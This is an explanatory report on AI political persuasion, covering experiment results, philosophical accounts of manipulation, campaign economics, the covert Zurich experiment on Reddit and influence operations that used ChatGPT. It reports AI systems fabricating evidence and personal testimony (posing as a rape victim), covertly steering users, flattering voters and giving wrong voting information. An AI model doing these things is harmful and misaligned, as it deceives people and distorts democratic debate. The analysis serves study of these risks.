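In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether the other person had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were actually inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means that differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion.

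Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as closely associated with persuasion. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the total number of claims accounted for 89%.

People are also bad at detecting the errors humans make. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so replacing a human campaigner with an AI could expose voters to fewer false claims or many more, depending on the model.

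Spot checks wouldn't protect a listener very well. At the *Science* study's overall accuracy of 81%, someone who checks three randomly chosen claims has a 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 53% chance of finding all three correct. At the same accuracy, a conversation with the unrestricted AI from the later experiments would contain about seven wrong claims out of roughly 37.

### What makes influence manipulative?

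Manipulation can involve true claims, and misleading someone with a false claim isn't always manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, but most of their views fit one of three accounts.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this account, contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them think it over. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test is too narrow, because peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reason. It also argues that the test is too broad, because people accept much of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, even when nobody is manipulating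 them, as when a traveller believes a stranger's directions to the station.

On the trickery account, a manipulator makes someone think or feel something mistaken. The philosopher Robert Noggle, whom Akbulut and colleagues cite, calls this a "faulty mental state". Such a state could be a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or too much attention to something unimportant. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) takes a related view but stresses secrecy, defining manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

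The third account of manipulation is about pressure. A persuader who keeps telling a donor that refusing would be selfish makes it unpleasant to say no, without giving them a better reason to donate. The donor may know exactly what is happening and hold no false beliefs. They can still refuse, so it isn't coercion.

The definitions that mention intent are hard to apply to AI. The simulated prosecutor sometimes failed to recognise its own fabrications, so it may not have intended to deceive anyone. But the intent of the people using the AI matters too. A campaign that knows its chatbot invents evidence, and keeps using the chatbot because it wins votes, is choosing to mislead people.

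Akbulut and colleagues separate the harm of the method from the harm of the result. Manipulating someone disrespects their ability to decide for themselves, even if the attempt fails or leads to a good decision. The European Union's AI Act, as they describe it, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A misleading chat that shifts someone's vote might fall outside such a rule, because it is hard to say what harm that voter suffered.

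We also can't tell how manipulative a conversation was from how much it changed someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in each conversation. The researchers either told it to use specific manipulative techniques or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The model's use of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how successful it was.

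### Three conversations about voting reform

A chatbot trying to persuade the retired nurse to support proportional representation could give her many true facts, including some that count against the policy, and let her take as long as she likes to consider them. This is not manipulation under any of the three accounts. She might be impressed by the number of facts without weighing each one, but that is like trusting a well-informed friend, and the chatbot has given her a fair basis for that trust.

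Now suppose every fact is true but the chatbot picks only those that help its case. It tells her that in 2024 Labour won nearly two-thirds of the seats with about a third of the votes. It leaves out that proportional systems often produce coalitions, whose policies the parties negotiate after the election. Lawyers and campaigners often argue like this, and their listeners expect it. Even the control group in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments read information cards that favoured one side.

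Whether this is manipulation depends largely on what the voter thinks she is getting. If the chatbot says it works for a campaign, she can ask what the other side would say. If it claims to be neutral, she may reasonably but wrongly conclude that she has heard the main arguments on both sides. She has then been tricked, even though every sentence was true. By this standard, if participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments believed the description of the AI as neutral, they were being tricked until the researchers explained the chatbots' purpose afterwards.

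In the third conversation, the claims come too fast to check. The AI in the expert experiments made about six claims per message. At one minute per claim, checking all 37 would take more than half an hour, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also ended conversations after four minutes of inactivity, which limited how long someone could spend checking claims between messages.

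This would count as bypassing her reasoning if it worked by leaving her no time to think of objections. It would be trickery if it made her believe the case was unanswerable when she just hadn't had time to answer it. The pressure account applies less easily because she can close the window, though she might give in just to stop the stream of arguments.

The experiments don't settle whether the flood of claims works this way. Persuasion fell when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, but that gave listeners both more time to think and fewer reasons to agree. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, yet months later the AI had kept 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders only 5%. This is some evidence that people thought at least as carefully about what the AI told them as about what the humans told them. A better test would give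 everyone the same 37 claims but let some people read them at their own pace, with time to check them. If those people were persuaded less, speed probably made it harder for the others to judge the claims.

### Is it legitimate to persuade people with a mass of information?

The best argument in favour of AI persuasion is that the AI gives people evidence instead of flattering or frightening them. Evidence was the most effective approach in the *Science* study. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, and falsehoods didn't seem to make it more persuasive. Its listeners could disagree, ask questions or leave.

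Defenders of AI persuasion can also point out that human campaigning is often selective and misleading. A voter who hears 20 mostly accurate claims about a tax from an AI may be better informed than one who sees a 30-second advertisement. Restricting the AI because it has too many good arguments would treat voters as unable to judge them.

The strongest argument against calling this rational persuasion is that people responded to inaccurate claims about as much as to accurate ones. Akbulut and colleagues say that in rational persuasion, the evidence has to withstand the listener's scrutiny. If scrutiny rarely catches false claims, surviving it is weak evidence that a claim is true. In the quiz with paid persuaders, Claude helped people when it argued for the right answer and misled many of them when it argued for the wrong one. An AI that can argue well for either side gives its owner more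 influence over what people believe, whatever the evidence supports.

The defender can reply that people who reason from false information are still reasoning, like a juror who convicts because she believed a lying witness. That is a good answer to the charge of bypassing reason, but it strengthens the charge of trickery, because the lie works only if the juror reasons from it.

The number of facts alone is therefore a poor reason to call a conversation manipulative. Much better reasons are that the AI hides whose side it is on, or that people keep using it when they know it gets a large share of its facts wrong. By that standard, a chatbot that openly argues for one side and checks its claims is legitimate. A chatbot with the most persuasive settings in the *Science* study is very hard to defend, because 30% of the claims made with those settings were inaccurate.

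Developers can address the second problem. In the Old Bailey experiments, the best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Training the model to detect fabrications didn't, on its own, reliably make it more honest. With human listeners, a developer could check each candidate reply for accuracy before the reward model picks the most persuasive one. If false claims are a by-product, this check should make the replies only slightly less persuasive.

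## How much of the effect survives in real campaigns?

Researchers can pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes, then measure their views straight away, but a campaign has to find voters, get them to answer and hold their attention. The effect then has to last until they vote, while the other side tries to win over the same people. Each step reduces what is left of the effect.

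### From a million phone numbers to 120 votes

Suppose a campaign has mobile numbers for a million voters and an AI that can text them all. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Step | Share who get through | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| The text arrives | 90% | 900,000 |
| The voter replies | 3% | 27,000 |
| The voter stays for ten minutes | One in three | 9,000 |
| The conversation changes their vote | 5% | 450 |
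| The change lasts until election day | 40% | 180 |
| The other side doesn't win them back | Two in three | 120 |

Here an AI that changes the vote of one in twenty people it talks to gains 120 votes from a million names. Making it twice as persuasive would add 120 votes, while raising the reply rate from 3% to 12% would add 360.

The table may understate the effect, since voters who leave early may still have changed their minds. It may also overstate it, because it is based on the assumption that people who reply are as open to persuasion as the people in experiments, and many of those who reply may already be supporters.

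### How long does the effect last?

Several studies questioned people again weeks or months after the conversation. All of them found that much of the effect had gone.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* study | One month | 36% to 42% |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Five weeks | 57% |
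| Lin and colleagues, United States | Over a month | 34% or 26%, depending on the method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | Five to ten months | 14% |

The two American election figures come from different methods. Lin and colleagues got the 34% by tracking individuals. For each point someone moved during the chat, about a third of a point remained when the researchers contacted them again. This figure also counts people whose answers moved for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's arguments. The researchers consider that a small problem because people answered before and after the chat only about eight minutes apart.

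The 26% figure comes from comparing people who had talked to opposing chatbots, so it keeps the benefit of random assignment. It amounts to less than one point on the candidate scale, and chance could explain it. In the researchers' simulations, though, this method detected a lasting effect only 41% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the effect had vanished. In the answers about voting, the gap in support for Harris was still about 3 percentage points, almost as large as on the first day, while the gap in support for Trump had disappeared.

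The share of the effect that remains also depends on the survey question. In the *Framework* experiment, which was about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, 57% of the effect on a three-question scale remained after five weeks. But the increase in the share of people who supported lower tuition fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so only 38% of it remained. The effect of the three-minute video of a human advocate lasted as well as the chatbot's on both measures, so conversation did not make the effect last longer in that experiment.

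The longest follow-up tracked the experiments with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the listeners again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

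These results suggest the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten, yet 14% of the AI's effect remained. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different models on different issues.

A campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before people vote. But its rivals will want to do the same, and ads to recruit people for these conversations tend to cost more as an election approaches.

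### What can the other side do?

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again during the presidential campaign. The participants had presumably seen plenty of real advertising from both sides by then, so the measured fading of the chatbot's effect already includes some of the opposing campaign's influence. But neither campaign was responding to what the chatbot had said, whereas a rival who knew its main arguments could reply to them directly.

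A rival could also attack the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warned some people about political bias before a short conversation with ChatGPT, and the warnings made it less persuasive. The strongest warning lowered people's ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations and made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A campaign could put such a warning in an ordinary advertisement and reach people who would never reply to its own chatbot.

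### What does it cost to start a conversation?

Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, and *Framework* argues that most studies of AI persuasion skip the first step. Campaigns spend heavily on getting people to receive their messages.

The researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot. They advertised the chat on Meta's social networks, advertised it again with an offer of $1, and priced the same conversation on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in surveys. They then worked out the cost of persuading one person:

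Cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share assumed to be persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement for a chat | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| The same with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| YouTube video ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

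The journal version, published in 2026, gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

The chatbot looks cheaper in the table, but that depends on assuming that its whole effect would survive in a real campaign and that only 1% of the video's would. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

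With the median answer, the YouTube ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots lost half of their effect outside the experiment, they would cost between $96 and $148 per persuaded voter, losing their advantage over the $100 ad. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance. They also found that people recruited through Meta seemed less engaged in the chats than those on Prolific. "Persuaded" here means supporting the tuition policy, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote.

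The reach of each method depends less on these assumptions. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad with the $1 offer, 73 (fewer than 1%) typed at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people.

### Why sceptics expect small effects

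Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that an ordinary message that many people see will usually have a larger total effect than a very persuasive one that few people see. The total effect is the number of people who see a message multiplied by its average effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times more persuasive than an average one.

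For chatbots, this means researchers have mostly measured persuasiveness, the factor that varies less. A campaign may gain more by doubling the number of people who answer than by using an AI that beats a world champion debater by 5 points. But the audience for chatbots need not be small. If millions of voters started talking to persuasive chatbots, the effect would be large by the same reasoning.

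Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce on a large scale, and that most people will still consume little political news, even if they use AI for other things. They think AI will matter more in politics by making it cheaper to monitor people and produce content, especially for groups that lacked the staff to do so. They also worry that governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

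Velez, one of that paper's four researchers, also led the eight-week field experiment in which a familiar chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income. The experiment supports both parts of the sceptics' case. The first problem was low exposure. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and after five weeks it had raised it with just a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the app, which raised the share of those people it had reached to 60% by the end.

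The second problem was that brief mentions didn't persuade people much. After adjusting for those who never saw an argument, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of what one openly persuasive conversation achieved. The covert chats contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. On a hypothetical ballot proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted votes by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 1 point, which could be chance.

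### Are cheap, repeated conversations the answer?

Sceptics can be answered that AI will get better and cheaper, and it has already improved. In the *Framework* experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads, with Claude models performing best.

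Low running costs save little when finding people to talk to is expensive. In the unpaid Meta test, running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation and finding someone to talk to it cost $3.63, so free AI would have lowered the total by little more than 1%. AI saves much more compared with human canvassers, who can talk to only one person at a time. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that chatbots could therefore help campaigns that can't afford a large staff. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising alone in the 2024 elections.

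Repeated conversations could make up for some of the fading. Suppose each conversation moves a voter by 5 points and 40% of the effect remains after each month. With monthly conversations, the total effect would be 5 + 2 = 7 points after the second conversation and 7.8 after the third, but it would never exceed 5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3 points. This assumes that every conversation works as well as the first and that the voter keeps coming back.

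No experiment has tested repeated, open persuasion of this kind over several months. The covert experiment provides weak evidence that more exposure doesn't always help. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Those conversations contained only passing mentions, though, so a series of full arguments might work better.

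### AI texting in the 2026 campaigns

American campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters before the November 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes language models loaded with campaign-approved material. They can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and some are also meant to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots to make voters feel heard.

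A campaign that texts voters directly doesn't have to pay for ads to recruit them, but the number of people who reply limits its reach more than the AI's capacity does. Suppose the campaign has a phone number for each of the 500,000 voters in a congressional district. With the invented percentages from the start of this section, 13,500 would reply. An AI that handles 3,000 conversations a day would finish in five days and gain about 60 votes.

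People may also object to campaigns using AI to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments require participants to talk to the AI and don't measure whether they consider this a legitimate way to campaign. A voter who resents a text from an AI can ignore it and may think less of the candidate who sent it.

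CBS News published its report on 30 October, before the votes were counted. For the Wisconsin Supreme Court election, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 case study by Convos, which sells an AI texting service. The case study is reasonable evidence that campaigns are using such tools, but Convos has a strong incentive to publicise its best results, so the study is poor evidence of how many votes the tools win.

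### When voters start the conversation

Some voters now ask chatbots for advice, so a campaign doesn't have to find them. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). ChatGPT told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races the news barely covers. A few facts might matter most in these races, if people change their views more on subjects they know less about.

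Chatbots sometimes go beyond comparing candidates and recommend one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of a mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, another candidate she was considering. Bass and Raman both advanced. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots have also given people wrong information about voting.

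Requests for voting recommendations are still a tiny share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of 250,000 American conversations in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Using earlier data, Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and that the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May.

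A small share can still mean many voters, because about half of American adults use chatbots. But AI companies control these chatbots, and a campaign can't simply instruct them to support its candidate. The chatbots may also strengthen the views a voter already has. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people may become more confident without learning more. A chatbot that fits its answers to please each voter would make people surer of their choices without helping either side overall.

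The companies themselves could secretly instruct a chatbot to favour one side, which a campaign can't do. The covert experiment suggests that users might notice. People who had the covertly persuasive chatbot were more likely than those who had the ordinary one to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the two groups didn't detectably differ in how much they used the app during the eight weeks.

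That experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade. It also depended on the subject coming up by chance, which it rarely did. A voter who asks a chatbot whom to support has already raised the subject, and will probably listen to more than a passing remark. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could watch for covert influence by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

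## What does this mean for online argument and public deliberation?

People who never answer a campaign's text messages may still argue about politics on an online forum. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost four million users on the discussion site Reddit, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster publicly awards it a "delta".

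### The Zurich experiment

The researchers described their method and results in a short anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. The generic version used only the post. The personalised version also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the third, the researchers trained GPT-4o to imitate comments that had earned deltas.

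The AI wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner before it went online. This form of best-of-k selection takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every reply with every other would take 120, but one wrong decision can eliminate the best reply. If the judge picks the more persuasive of two replies 70% of the time, the best of the 16 wins all four rounds only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time, which is still about four times its chance of being picked at random.

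| Replies | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% (13 to 25) |
| Generic AI | 16.8% (12 to 23) |
| AI imitating past winners | 9.0% (5 to 14) |
| Human users | 2.7% (2 to 3) |

Personal data added only 1.2 percentage points. If the 478 posts in the analysis were split about evenly between the three versions, the interval around that difference runs from about −7 to 10 points. The data may have helped a little, as in the *Science* study, or not at all.

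Replies that imitated past winners did worse than generic replies by about 8 percentage points, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The choice of model may explain some of the gap, because the generic replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

The comparison with humans is the most striking result but also the least reliable. The researchers didn't assign posts to human repliers at random. The human figure also includes every direct reply to a post, even hasty ones, while the AI always submitted the winner of 16 drafts. A fairer comparison is with users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic AI did better than about 96% of them, and the personalised AI better than about 98%.

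The researchers also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts the AI had answered, because those posts were later deleted. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%. That is still well above the human rate, although the two rates are calculated differently.

A delta is weaker evidence of persuasion than it may seem. The posters came to the forum to hear opposing arguments, they lost nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody asked them a month later what they thought. The experiment shows that AI can win arguments by a real community's standard, but we can't convert its results into points on an attitude scale.

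### Invented people

Some of the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. The AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past, in 43% of the comments. It appealed to personal experience in 65% and to outside sources, such as studies or laws, in 75%.

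Earlier research on the forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI with people replying in the same threads, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An AI has never had a childhood, held a job or been assaulted, so its personal testimony was invented. Most people would treat a survivor's account as evidence about how survivors feel, but it is evidence only if a survivor wrote it. Inventing such testimony is a clear case of manipulation under the trickery account. The researchers didn't randomly vary whether the AI could pretend to be someone, so we don't know how many of the deltas depended on invented testimony. An honest AI might have earned almost as many or far fewer.

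### Why the results were never published

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments.

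Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers hadn't asked users for consent, but told the model that profiled them that they had consented. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee at the researchers' university had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding.

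The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Then Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers decided not to publish, apologised, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The study's leader received a formal warning, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews.

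Even if the experiment had to be secret, it didn't need false claims of rape or profiles of people's ethnicity and politics. Its best defence is that real manipulators don't ask permission, so only a covert test could show whether people would notice. According to the draft, no user raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. But the moderators say they have helped other researchers who approached them first. The forum could, for example, have asked for volunteers willing to receive some AI replies at unannounced times over several months.

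Much of the harm falls on people who never received an AI reply. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Real survivors who post there now have to convince readers that they aren't bots.

### A public record of changed minds

Each delta links a person's stated opinion to a reply that changed it, and the same thread usually contains replies that failed, which makes these threads excellent training data for audience tuning. A developer can train a model to imitate the successful replies, as the Zurich researchers did, or pair each successful reply with a failed one from the same thread and train a reward model to tell them apart.

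The Zurich researchers did not try the second method. Reward models helped much more than imitation in the *Science* study, so the 9% success rate of the Zurich imitation model is weak evidence of how much a system could learn from the forum. But the forum's record is flawed, because early replies are more likely to earn a delta than late ones, and the posters are people willing to admit in public that they were wrong. Arguments that persuade them may not persuade someone who has no intention of changing their mind.

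Retraction Watch, citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI has used posts from the forum to test how persuasive its models are. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI worked with a downloaded copy of the posts and didn't experiment on people without their consent. That avoids the ethical problem, but a test on old posts can't measure whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

An operator with covert accounts can also collect data from its own comments, using the results of the first thousand to choose what to write in the next thousand. The accounts needn't be unusually active. The Zurich experiment's 34 accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, which is on average less than one comment per account every two days.

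Hiding the deltas isn't an easy way to protect the forum, because they reward people for arguing well and show readers which arguments worked. Both are much of the reason to have the forum.

### Covert influence campaigns

Governments and their contractors have used AI in covert campaigns too, mostly for more ordinary work. Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT this way and describes some cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of misuse, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran.

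OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the largest operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. The operation's tactics included mass posting, forged documents and false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended.

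Two later campaigns from 2026 had narrower aims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably based in China, that produced comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate, and the argument about electricity could be right even though a covert campaign promoted it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes Russian accounts that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel.

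In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian operation with much greater reach. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that these employees, rather than an AI, produced much of its published research. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

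OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. An Iranian operation exposed at the same time placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, but its AI-written social media comments drew little attention.

The quality of the AI's writing doesn't seem to explain which campaigns spread. In a Russian-linked case from the February 2026 report, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more. This fits the evidence from election campaigns that finding an audience is harder than persuading it.

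None of these figures measures persuasion. Views don't show that anyone changed their mind, and an official denial shows that a claim worried someone, not that the public believed it. The evidence is also biased in both directions. Operators have reason to exaggerate their success when they report to their superiors. But OpenAI can see only the operators who use its models, and the Chinese operation also ran other models on its own computers, so the best-hidden campaigns may not appear in any report.

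### Who gains from cheap persuasion?

Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran experiments with expert persuaders, describe two ways AI could concentrate influence. Governments, companies and campaigns with the most money might get the best systems and use them to replace human persuaders. Or everyone might have the same systems, and the companies that build them would gain power by deciding what the systems will argue for.

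Suppose, with invented numbers, that two campaigns use the same AI and each moves voters 5 points towards its own side. A voter who talks to both ends up where they started. If the developer trains the AI to argue less forcefully for one campaign, so that it moves voters by only 3 points, the other campaign gains a net 2 points with every voter who talks to both, even though the two campaigns paid the same price. If the AI refuses to argue for one campaign, the other gains 5 points.

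Developers already make such choices. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while other leading models complied. Few people will object to that refusal, but more would object if a model refused to argue for a tax cut or for stricter regulation of AI companies.

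Open models weaken both arguments for concentration, because a campaign that a developer turns away could train one instead. But the small Llama in the *Science* study relied on GPT-4o to choose its replies, so the campaign might still partly depend on large developers.

Having an audience and the money to test messages on it may therefore be a bigger advantage than access to the best model. Popular accounts, platforms and well-funded campaigns already have these, and cheap AI doesn't give them to anyone else.

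AI will probably help small groups compete if they can already reach people but can't afford staff. A tenants' association with 2,000 email addresses could use it to offer every member a long conversation about a planning decision, with answers to their particular questions. A new group with no members would still have to find people to talk to.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, since it works by supplying information. For that to happen, they say, the AI has to be more accurate than whatever people would otherwise have heard, and people have to be able to take in the information.

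The first condition won't be met automatically. Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the AI was free to lie, it could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. People who talked to the AI that argued for the theory rated it as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people who talked to the one that argued against it.

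The truth did have an advantage in what people passed on. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the AI's arguments against the conspiracy had made their posts much better, while its arguments for the conspiracy had little effect. If real posts are similar, people may repeat fewer of an AI's falsehoods on a forum than they come to believe. They may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.

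### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also fit its words to an audience to find a statement that people with opposing views will accept. Google DeepMind built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and equal discussion can lead people to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

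Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model used these opinions to draft several group statements. A separate reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counted the predicted rankings as votes to select the winning drafts. The members criticised these drafts, and the system wrote and selected new versions that took the criticisms into account.

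People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The experiments involved 5,734 people, and the results held up in an online citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so a trained facilitator might have done better.

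The researchers found that successful statements kept to the majority's position but included dissenting views. How well a minority does depends partly on how the system combines its predictions. Imagine a group of five and two drafts, with each person's predicted approval out of 7:

| | Ann | Bill | Cara | Dev | Eve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 |

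Three of the five prefer draft A, so it wins a majority vote, even though Dev and Eve strongly dislike it. Draft B has the higher average and nobody rejects it. Rankings alone don't show how strongly Dev and Eve object. The round of criticism gives them another chance to object, but someone still has to choose the rule for picking a draft, and that choice can matter more than the quality of the writing.

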